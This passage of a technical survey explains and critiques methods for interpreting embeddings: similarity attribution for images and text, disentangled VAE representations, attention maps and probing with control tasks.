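| None (random scores) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

RELAX does worse than chance because the pixels that keep a normal X-ray similar to itself are often the ones that make it look normal, and these lower the probability of "abnormal". This isn't a defect in the method. When the corpus came from the X-ray's own class, RELAX scored 0.70 for adding pixels and the contrastive method scored 0.84. The contrastive method did better in nearly all of the team's comparisons across three datasets, and even a corpus of one image could work well.

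The examples can also be captions if the model is CLIP, whose image and text encoders embed into the same space. Using "This is a photo of a [noun]" as the corpus, Lin and colleagues could highlight either the bicycle or the car in a picture that contained both, and in another picture they separated a bee from the flower it sat on. They warn that the method cannot explain similarity to a corpus that the model has learned nothing about. It still produces a heat map in that case, so the user has to check separately whether the model has learned about the corpus.

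*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) compares an image with a single reference item, which can be another image or a caption. The method makes 1,000 copies of the image, each with a random half hidden, and ranks them by their distance from the reference. It then adds up the masks of the closest 10% and subtracts the masks of the farthest 10%. Meijer and Bos first tried weighting each mask by its distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so the weights were almost equal.

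When Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a bee with one of a fly, the wings made the two embeddings more similar and the stripes made them less similar. Deleting pixels confirmed only part of this. Removing the least fly-like pixels moved the bee much closer to the fly, but removing the most fly-like ones had about as little effect as removing random ones. Meijer and Bos attribute this small effect to the model's already high confidence that the photograph showed a bee.

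The settings can matter as much as the reference. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when each mask left at most 10% of the pixels visible, and the car's body when each left 20% or more visible. Meijer and Bos suggest that the model may treat wheels as parts of a bicycle when nothing else is visible. Neither map is wrong, but users who see only one will draw different conclusions depending on which one it is.

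### Splitting a similarity into word pairs

These methods hold the reference fixed and score the parts of one input. Someone asking why a search engine matched a query to a document may also want to know which word in the query matched which word in the document.

The toy encoder makes this easy. Text A has the word vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and text B has (1, 0) and (0, −1). Their embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the dot product is 0. Multiplying out the sums splits this into four pairs:

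| | B's first word (1, 0) | B's second word (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's first word (1, 0)** | +1 | 0 |
| **A's second word (0, 1)** | 0 | −1 |

Here the similarity is 0 because one pair of words agrees completely and another disagrees completely, but a 0 could also mean that the texts are unrelated. Scores for single words can hide this kind of cancellation. If B's words were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the score for A's first word would be 1 − 1 = 0, because it would agree with one and disagree with the other. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* gives this multiplication of the two embeddings as the reason similarity needs scores for pairs.

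Attention in real encoders mixes information from different words, so an embedding is not a sum of fixed word vectors. Some search models, such as ColBERT, compare texts through their final token vectors. For each query token, ColBERT finds the most similar token vector in the document, and the score is the sum of these similarities. The matched pairs are easy to display. But according to the survey, a match between two final vectors is not a match between two input words, because attention has mixed in information from other words.

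In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) derive the same arithmetic as in the toy example for Siamese encoders, which embed two texts with the same network and then compare the results. Let e be the encoder, a and b the two texts as token embeddings, and r_a and r_b reference inputs made of padding tokens, with the same lengths as a and b.

Möller and colleagues apply integrated gradients to all output coordinates at once. They compute the Jacobian, a table with the slope of every output coordinate with respect to every input number, at many points on the straight line from r_a to a. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian, J_a. By completeness,

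e(a) − e(r_a) = J_a (a − r_a)

The right-hand side is a sum over input numbers, so we can group it by token. This gives one vector per token, u₁, u₂ and so on, for that token's total effect on the embedding, including its effect through other positions. The same procedure gives v₁, v₂ and so on for text b. Both embeddings, measured from their references, are now sums of token vectors, as in the toy encoder, and multiplying out gives

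[e(a) − e(r_a)] · [e(b) − e(r_b)] = sum of u_i · v_j over all token pairs

The numbers u_i · v_j form a matrix with a row for each token of a and a column for each token of b.

The left-hand side is not quite the similarity. Multiplied out, it is

e(a) · e(b) − e(r_a) · e(b) − e(a) · e(r_b) + e(r_a) · e(r_b)

and only the first term is the number to explain. In the exact version of the method, the team removes the others by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding, so that the reference lies at zero. Cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of length zero, so they also switch to the dot product. Because these changes alter the similarities, the model needs fine-tuning afterwards. The approximate version leaves the model alone and assumes that the three extra terms are close to zero because padding tokens contain no information. Users can check this assumption by computing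 the three terms.

The exact version is somewhat less accurate. On a standard benchmark of human similarity ratings, the best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with the ratings, compared with 87.6 for the same model without the adjustments. Both figures use cosine similarity. With the dot product, which is the score the method splits up, the adjusted model reached 82.6.

The Jacobians also take a lot of computation, and more for earlier layers. When the team started from the token vectors at layer nine, 50 points on the line were enough for the pair scores to match the similarity to within about 0.005. Layer seven needed 1,000 points for comparable precision. For the earliest layers of this model, the error had not begun to shrink at 2,500 points, the most the team could compute. A RoBERTa model, however, came within about 0.01 even when they started from the input.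 Most of the published examples therefore start from later layers, so a weaker form of the survey's objection to ColBERT applies to them too.

In one example from layer nine, the method linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". In another, "poorly" lowered the similarity score. At layer 11, 38% of all token pairs had negative scores. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so a short list of the top matches can be badly misleading for a particular pair of sentences. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when 78% of all token pairs were included. The models relied most on nouns and verbs.

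Möller and colleagues call the scores provably correct because they add up to the similarity. However, as with "not" and "bad" in the complaint classifier, a pair of words can have a score of zero even if removing one of them would change the similarity.

### Captions and images

The derivation does not require the two encoders to be the same. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) applies the approximate version to CLIP, with a black image as the reference on the image side. This gives a score for every pair of a caption token and an image patch. A user can select a word to get a heat map of the image, or draw a box in the image to see which words match it.

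The team tested this on about 3,500 captioned photographs from the COCO collection, in which people had drawn boxes around objects. For each object the caption mentioned, they checked whether the patch with the highest score for that word lay inside the box. They also removed patches in order of their scores, plotted the similarity as it fell, and measured the area under the curve. The table gives both results for OpenAI's original CLIP model.

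| Method | Top patch inside the box | Area when removing patches (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79% | 16.3 |
| Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method | 55% | 21.0 |
| Multiplying late token and patch vectors | 38% | 20.9 |
| InteractionLIME, a version of LIME for pairs | 35% | 20.3 |
| Multiplying final token and patch vectors | 21% | 24.0 |
| Random order | not reported | 20.5 |

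On the removal test, the other four methods did about as well as a random order or worse. InteractionLIME was competitive only when the team removed words from the caption.

How often the attributions fall inside the boxes depends on the model as well as the attribution method. For a CLIP model trained on a different collection, LAION, the top patch was inside the box 63% of the time, and 83% after fine-tuning on COCO captions without any boxes. The attribution method was the same both times, so the difference comes from the model. Before the fine-tuning, the share of positive scores that fell inside the box ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards.

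In photographs with two different objects, a word's score for its own object was positive in 97% of cases, and its score for the other object was negative in 66%. A mismatch thus often lowers the similarity CLIP computes instead of leaving it unchanged. The team confirmed this by replacing one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one. Both the overall similarity and the score linking the word to the box fell in 95% of cases. On a larger set of captions written from templates, the similarity fell in 89% of cases and the score in 74%.

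About half of the clear failures involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Training may never have required CLIP to distinguish a bat from the rest of a baseball game, because a caption that mentions one usually fits the other. Moeller and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues and caution against assuming that their own scores are guaranteed to be faithful.

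### In what respect two inputs match

As Möller and colleagues acknowledge, pair scores can show which features matter for a similarity but not why they matter. This is a smaller problem for text, where readers can often infer the reason from the words. In images, a heat map that highlights the sleeves of two shirts does not show whether the model responded to the color, the cut or the fabric. Even in text, a single similarity score mixes several things, which the survey lists as similar meaning, related topics, paraphrase, relevance to a query, and simple word overlap.

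One remedy it describes is to divide the embedding into parts and train each part to track one aspect of meaning. S3BERT does this with sentence graphs that record aspects such as quantities, negation and who did what to whom. Fine-tuning adjusts each part until its similarity scores match those of the corresponding piece of the graph, while a leftover part keeps the overall similarity close to the original model's. For "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", the overall similarity is 0.76, raised by the shared concepts and lowered by the different quantities. However, users must choose the aspects in advance, and the individual numbers within each part still can't be interpreted.

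Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, look for the aspects automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of an image collection and call its learned directions concepts. To find out how much concept k matters for the similarity s of embeddings a and b, they subtract it from one embedding at a time and add up the two drops:

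importance of k = [s(a, b) − s(a without k, b)] + [s(a, b) − s(a, b without k)]

For a striped shirt and a striped blouse from a fashion dataset, the heat map for the most important of 1,500 concepts covered the stripes. The four image patches in the whole collection that most activated this concept also showed stripes, so the team named it the stripe concept. Other important concepts appeared to represent the neckline and curves. One seemed to track the contrast between a garment and its background, which has nothing to do with fashion. A heat map alone would be unlikely to reveal this concept, but a shop that knew about it could remove its influence from search results.

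The importance scores can also be used as a search query. A search for pairs of garments with a similar pattern of scores returned pairs that matched in the same respect, such as two striped shirts or two shirts with similar necklines. Pairs with about the same overall similarity often matched in some other way.

To test faithfulness, Roberts and colleagues used a linear model to predict the cosine similarity of image pairs from the importance scores. The predictions had an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Scores from blurring parts of the images reached 0.73, and gradient scores 0.74. However, the team also proves that the importance scores always add up to twice the similarity if the learned directions reproduce the embeddings exactly and the similarity is a dot product. A high R² is therefore largely built into the method, which makes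 it weaker evidence than it looks. It would be just as high if the concept named "stripes" stood for something else.

The names depend on people looking at a few patches, and the team did not test whether users understand these explanations of similarity. They also note that the method assumes embeddings are sums of directions, so it may miss more abstract similarities, such as two pictures in which different objects stand in the same relation to each other.

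## Image autoencoders trained to have separate, meaningful coordinates

S3BERT ties parts of an embedding to aspects of meaning that people choose in advance. In a more ambitious earlier effort, image researchers trained networks on unlabeled pictures, hoping that each coordinate would come to track one property without anyone assigning it. A common test set, dSprites, contains white figures on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. These properties are called the factors of the data. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines a disentangled representation as one in which a single coordinate responds to changes in a single factor and hardly to changes in the others. One coordinate would give the figure's size and another its rotation, so a user could read an embedding like a row of a table. Researchers also expected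 such embeddings to carry over to new tasks and to need fewer labeled examples.

### The variational autoencoder and its penalty

An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder that tries to redraw the image from that vector. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs two numbers for each coordinate j, a mean μ_j and a noise level σ_j. The decoder receives

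z_j = μ_j + σ_j × ε_j

where ε_j is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Training minimizes

loss = reconstruction error + β × ½ × sum over j of (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1)

The sum penalizes information. A coordinate with mean 0 and noise 1 for every image adds nothing to the sum, but it gives the decoder no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and noise 0.1 is much more informative and adds 3.8. The ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE uses a higher value, so an informative coordinate lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction a good deal.

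Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a blurry dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the position over four coordinates, while the β-VAE, with β = 150, used two. Raising β usually makes the reconstruction worse. In another experiment, they gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. It encoded position first, then size, shape and finally rotation, probably because a shape in the wrong place gets the most pixels wrong. If β is too high, the model minimizes its loss by encoding nothing. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) finds an optimal β in a model simple enough to analyze exactly.

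### A round cloud has no preferred axes

Suppose the only factors are size and tilt, and both follow independent standard bell curves. If we plot each image as a point, we get a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = 0.71 × size + 0.71 × tilt

v = −0.71 × size + 0.71 × tilt

The cloud looks the same as before, and u and v again follow independent bell curves. A decoder that converts u and v back into size and tilt before drawing produces the same images with the same frequencies. Someone who sees only the images therefore cannot tell whether the true factors are size and tilt or u and v. But changing u alone changes both size and tilt, so u and v are useless as named columns.

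Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem arises for independent factors with any continuous distributions, not just bell curves. Two or more such factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every new coordinate depend on every factor but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

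This holds even for factors that are spread evenly over a range, although their cloud is a square whose sides seem to reveal the axes. The proof converts each factor to its percentile and then to the matching point on a bell curve, rotates the resulting round cloud, and converts everything back. For example, a shape at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for tilt becomes the point (1, 0). The rotation takes it to (0.71, −0.71), which converts back to the 76th and 24th percentiles. Doing this to every image gives the same evenly filled square, with no trace of the mixing. The remix is curved, so a linear decoder could not undo it, and independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method, can recover non-Gaussian factors from linear mixtures. But neural networks are flexible enough to undo the curve.

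Any method that finds the true factors in unlabeled data must therefore rely on assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues stress that suitable assumptions may well hold in practice.

### Twelve thousand models

They also tested how well the methods of the time worked. They trained more than 12,000 models, one for each combination of six VAE variants, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

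On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Users have no reliable way to recognize the lucky runs, because all six measures require the true factors, which are unknown for unlabeled pictures. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were not reliable substitutes. Good settings also did not transfer well. The team picked the best setting for one dataset and measure, then compared it with a randomly chosen one. The picked setting did at least as well 81% of the time with a new random seed on the same dataset and measure, 59% of the time on a different dataset with the same measure, and 55% of the time when both the dataset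 and the measure were different.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labeled examples needed for a later task. This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few models were well disentangled and the team did not test whether people found the embeddings easier to interpret. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

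### Why the axes often lined up anyway

Some runs did separate the factors well. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this to the encoder adding noise to each coordinate independently, which makes the training loss lower for some choices of axes than for others. They assume people made the noise independent for convenience.

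Suppose that changing the size by one unit moves the image 100 in pixel space, changing the tilt by one unit moves it 10, and the two movements are at right angles. If size and tilt have their own coordinates, the encoder can use a noise level of 0.01 for size and 0.1 for tilt, and each adds a squared error of 1. If the coordinates are instead u and v, one unit of either moves the image 71, so both need a noise level of 0.014 to keep the error the same. The sum in the loss is then 1.6 higher. Training therefore favors separate coordinates, but only because size and tilt affect the image to different degrees. If both moved it equally far, the loss would be the same for either set of axes.

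Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this explanation by replacing the β-VAE's independent noise with a more flexible kind and changing nothing else. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, one disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. The original score had a standard deviation of 0.30 over ten random seeds, so even with independent noise the result depended heavily on the seed.

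A β-VAE's bias toward certain axes helps only if those axes happen to match the factors people care about. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) trained a network to add faint patterns to each image so that a mixed encoding gave a lower loss than a separated one, without changing the true factors. For each factor, they measured how much more the best coordinate revealed about it than the second best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The β-VAE's average on Shapes3D fell from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder, whose training favors no particular axes. Random noise of the same strength did not lower the β-VAE's score (0.66). Much of the earlier success thus depended on how the test images were drawn, and Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real photographs have the same convenient structure.

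### What extra information adds

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) describes two ways to avoid the impossibility result: restrict how the factors combine to form the data, or constrain how the factors are distributed. Much of the later work takes the second approach by using side information.

Suppose we know when each image was taken. In the morning, size has a variance of 4 and tilt a variance of 1, and in the afternoon the variances are swapped. The cloud is now a wide ellipse in the morning and a tall one in the afternoon. The rotated coordinates u and v have equal variances, but their correlation is −0.6 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon. Size and tilt are uncorrelated in both periods, so we can distinguish them from rotated coordinates such as u and v. With the morning data alone, we could stretch the ellipse into a circle, and the coordinates would stay uncorrelated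 however we rotated it, but no single stretch turns both ellipses into circles.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) turned this idea into a general theorem in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. The side information can be a time index, the recent past or anything else that changes the distribution of the factors in enough different ways. They train a network to distinguish real pairs of data and side information from shuffled pairs. The factors can then be recovered except for their order and scale, and each factor's scale may be stretched unevenly.

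Experimental conditions can play the same role as time. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies the idea to cells under different treatments and adds the assumption that each treatment shifts only a few factors. *DSReg* (2026) studies models that predict embeddings instead of pixels and whose embeddings form a round Gaussian cloud. It uses the pattern of dependencies among the factors to determine the axes.

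These theorems show what is possible under the right assumptions, but they don't guarantee that a trained network will achieve it. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the main results on side information assume unlimited data and give no guidance on how much is enough. Zietlow and colleagues also used their altered images to test two methods that use the order of images in a sequence. PCL, which is not a VAE, had a score on Shapes3D that hardly changed (0.44 before, 0.47 after). SlowVAE assumes that few factors change much from one image to the next and comes with a proof that the factors can be recovered. Despite this proof, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13, so it had apparently relied more on the convenient structure of the original images than on their order.

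Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered without side information if each one changes the data at right angles to the others, every combination of factor values can occur, and some technical conditions hold. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but they count as separate factors because a heated room on a mountain is possible. The team trained 720 models on artificial data that met these conditions. Models without the right-angle constraint consistently failed to find the factors, while models with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

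This result is compatible with the impossibility result, although the paper presents it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues showed that success is impossible without assumptions, and Simon and colleagues add some. Their theorem for independent factors even excludes cases with more than one Gaussian factor, so it does not apply to the round cloud. Tests on artificial data cannot settle whether the properties a user wants to name meet the required conditions in real data.

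### Heat maps for single coordinates

If training does separate the factors, input attribution might work better too, because a heat map of the pixels that matter for one coordinate could show what that coordinate stands for. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on dSprites and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each dataset they trained 120 VAEs with a penalty strength β of 1, 5 or 10. Half were β-VAEs and half were TC-VAEs, a variant that penalizes statistical dependence between coordinates. They explained each coordinate separately with a gradient-based version of SHAP, without merging the scores into one label-free map.

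The maps were hard to read. One coordinate responded to the inside of a square in one image but only to its edges in a similar image. Another responded strongly to one digit but hardly at all to a similar-looking digit.

The team then measured how similar the maps of different coordinates were and how evenly the importance of each pixel was spread over the coordinates. The table shows the rank correlation between β and each of these two measures, which can range from −1 to 1.

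| | MNIST | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| β and the similarity of the maps | −0.15 | +0.43 |
| β and the even spread of importance | −0.56 | −0.76 |

On dSprites, the maps became more alike as the penalty grew. If a stronger penalty made coordinates focus on different parts of the image, all four numbers would be clearly negative. Importance became concentrated in fewer coordinates, but the spread stayed fairly close to its maximum, so most pixels still mattered to several coordinates.

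The experiment does not quite show that disentanglement and readable maps are unrelated, because Crabbé and van der Schaar used β as a stand-in for disentanglement instead of measuring it. β is a poor stand-in, given how much the random seed mattered in the study by Locatello and colleagues. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) gives another reason, showing that β typically controls only how much the encodings of different images overlap. Also, maps that differ from each other are not necessarily easy to interpret.

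Their explanation of the result is still convincing, and it would apply even to a perfectly disentangled model. Suppose a white bar has its left edge at L and its right edge at R. Its size is R − L and its position is (L + R)/2. Both depend on the same two edges, so the coordinates for size and position should highlight the same pixels.

Combining the two strategies therefore has limited benefit. Disentangling does not improve the label-free scores of a whole embedding, because those scores do not depend on the axes. It can help with single coordinates, but a better way to find out what a coordinate means than a heat map is to change it, keep the others fixed and decode the result, as Burgess and colleagues did. The decoded images show whether the bar grows or slides sideways. This method requires a decoder, which most embedding models used for search do not have.

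## Linking a transformer's internal vectors to words and known properties

Researchers can link a language model's vectors to things that already have names without using a decoder, such as the word at a position or the properties people associate with that word. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried both to find out how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog. They aimed to infer relations between words from attention maps and to predict properties of words from embeddings. They concluded that neither method explains what the models represent, but their evidence supports only a narrower conclusion about each method.

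### Does a vector still stand for its word?

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, often called the token's residual stream. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that information moves between tokens' streams only in the attention blocks. Each block has several heads. For each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions it can read from, then uses them to average those positions' transformed vectors. Visualization tools draw the weights as lines between words. A thick line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" suggests that the head detects that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog.

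This reading assumes that each vector still represents the word at its position. Suppose that in the phrase "the river bank flooded", the first layer adds half the vector for "river" to the vector for "bank". In the second layer, the position of "flooded" gives all its weight to the position of "bank" and copies the vector there. The map shows a single line, from "flooded" to "bank", but a third of what "flooded" received came from "river".

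Abdelhalim and colleagues compared the vectors in each layer with the token embeddings they started from. Cosine similarity had dropped substantially by the middle layers, though the paper gives no figures. They conclude that deeper vectors no longer correspond to individual tokens, but low similarity alone doesn't show this, because a vector can change direction and still keep the information about its token. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0, but reversing the rotation recovers (1, 0) exactly.

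In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran 408 short texts through BERT and tried to identify the token at each position from its vector, choosing among the tokens of the same text. Looking up the nearest input embedding worked well up to layer 4 and then steadily less well, which fits the later replication. But when they first trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings, they recovered 93% of the tokens even from the last layer.

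They also measured how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input token. The table shows the share of the total response that comes from the token at the vector's own position.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

The texts had 58 tokens on average, so 10.7% is still about six times an even share. But most of the response in the last layer belongs to other tokens.

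Both results can be true because a vector can identify its word even if it mostly encodes other things. Suppose 10 of BERT's 768 coordinates stored the token and the rest stored the topic of the sentence, all varying by similar amounts. A linear map could recover the token every time, but the similarity between two such vectors would mostly depend on their topics. Recovering the token is also weak evidence of what a vector mainly encodes if everything else about the text can be recovered too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models turn different texts into different sequences of vectors, and reconstructs the exact text from these vectors.

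Models that predict the next token may change their vectors more than BERT does. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the vectors of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position and its neighbors. The probes had to choose from the whole vocabulary, which is harder than choosing from the tokens in one text. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Wars" and "Star" fell sharply in the early layers. The same happened at the last token of multi-token words such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Other tokens did not show this pattern.

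Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it builds a representation of *Star Wars*. The vector at "Wars" would then represent the films rather than wars. "Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a linear probe finds only information stored in a simple form. The drop is also an unreliable sign of a unit of meaning. When the team used it to extract such units from Wikipedia articles, 45% of the sequences from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% from Llama-3-8b.

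Other studies also find that the middle and later layers are harder to read as words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes for the visible token become less accurate in the middle layers. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that looking up the nearest token stopped giving interpretable results from layer 8 on. *TIDE* (2026) treats this loss of token identity as a design flaw and proposes a transformer that supplies the token's identity at every layer, rather than only once as in the standard design.

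### What attention maps leave open

Attention maps have a second problem, which is that different maps can produce the same output, even if every vector stands for its own word. Suppose a head reads from three tokens and takes the numbers 0, 1 and 2 from them. Its output is 1 with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and also with weights of 0, 1 and 0. The two maps show the head reading from different tokens, but the rest of the network receives the same value.

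Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives generally exist when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT). They propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both maps have the same effective attention weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These weights don't add to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they can't be read as shares.

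The correction can change how attention is interpreted. Earlier work found that BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence. The peak at this token disappears in the effective attention, so it did not affect those layers' output.

Brunner and colleagues also summarize an older debate about simpler networks with one attention layer. Jain and Wallace constructed different attention weights that left a model's decision unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that such weights are easy to find but showed that the alternative weights do worse on a simple diagnostic task, so the original weights are not arbitrary. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and found that the output changed sooner when they chose weights by gradient rather than by size.

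To test whether the maps respond to disruption, Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the scores behind the attention weights, and swapped positions. The resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks sensible even after such disruptions, looking sensible is not evidence that the model has found a relation. However, they report no measure of how structured the maps were, so this result depends on their visual impression.

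Attention maps are still useful for showing which positions a head reads from, but finding out whether the head connects two words because one is a kind of the other requires changing the words and running the model again.

### Predicting the properties people list

The second half of the replication avoids the mixing problem by using BERT's embeddings from before the first layer, when they contain no information from other words. It tries to use a noun's embedding to predict what people know about the noun.

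The data come from the McRae feature norms, a psychology dataset in which 30 participants listed features for each of 541 concrete nouns. The published lists include only features that at least five of them named (*Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* describes the procedure). The list for "celery" includes "is green", "is crunchy", "is stringy", "has stalks" and "grows in gardens". The lists contain 2,526 different features in total.

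A probe for this task compresses the 768 coordinates of an embedding into 25 numbers and predicts all the features from those. Researchers train it on nine tenths of the nouns and test it on the rest. They compare the ten features it ranks highest with the noun's real list using F1, a score that combines the share of the ten that are correct with the share of the real list they cover. If a noun has 13 features and three of the ten predictions are correct, the score is 0.26. The average on the McRae norms was 0.25.

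In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) compared this score with several controls, and *LLMs Explain't* reports the same numbers. For the shuffled control, they gave each noun its original number of features but picked the features at random. For the random control, they filled the table with random numbers. They also estimated an upper bound by predicting the feature table from itself with the same method. Besides McRae, they used the larger Buchanan norms and the Binder norms, in which people rated words on 62 scales such as brightness. Prediction scores on the Binder norms are rank correlations.

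| | Real features | Upper bound | Shuffled features | Upper bound for shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In the table in *LLMs Explain't*, the shuffled features' scores are less than half those of the real features on all three norms, although the text reports that they reached "nearly the same scores". On the McRae norms, the shuffled scores are close to their own upper bound (0.10 and 0.13), which is the comparison Herasimchyk and colleagues had made.

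Shuffled features were still somewhat predictable, even though a noun's embedding contains no information about which features the noun was randomly assigned. This is probably because some features remained much more common than others, so guessing the common ones for every noun was often right. If all 2,526 features were equally likely, guessing would score less than 0.01.

In the table, the real score is well above the shuffled one, so embeddings help to predict which features people list. But 0.25 doesn't measure how much information about these features the embeddings contain, since the method scores only 0.27 when it is given the answers as input. This upper bound is low partly because 67% of the McRae features belong to only one noun, and a probe can't learn such a feature from the other nouns. The upper bound is different for the Buchanan features, so we can't conclude from the scores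 of 0.25 for McRae and 0.18 for Buchanan that BERT represents the McRae features better.

In another control, the team replaced only the categories, so a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But all the other features stayed correct, so we should expect a small drop. A score for the replaced features alone would have been more informative.

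The strangest result was on the Binder norms, where the correlation was still 0.71 after the team replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. They suggest that the many ties among these differences make the rankings easy to match. Embeddings may well also contain some information about word length, even if it has nothing to do with meaning.

Herasimchyk and colleagues propose that the probes mostly pick up which words are similar. For each McRae noun, they compared its ten nearest neighbors by predicted features with its ten nearest by real features. The overlap was 37% for the real features, and 19% for shuffled features and for random numbers alike. A probe could predict that a raven has wings because its embedding is close to those of other birds, even if nothing in the embedding represents wings.

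### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more general way to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. They call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

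| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network could have achieved its accuracy mostly by memorizing, even though all three probes seem equally good at identifying parts of speech. Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

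Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags do not resemble language, because they force a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

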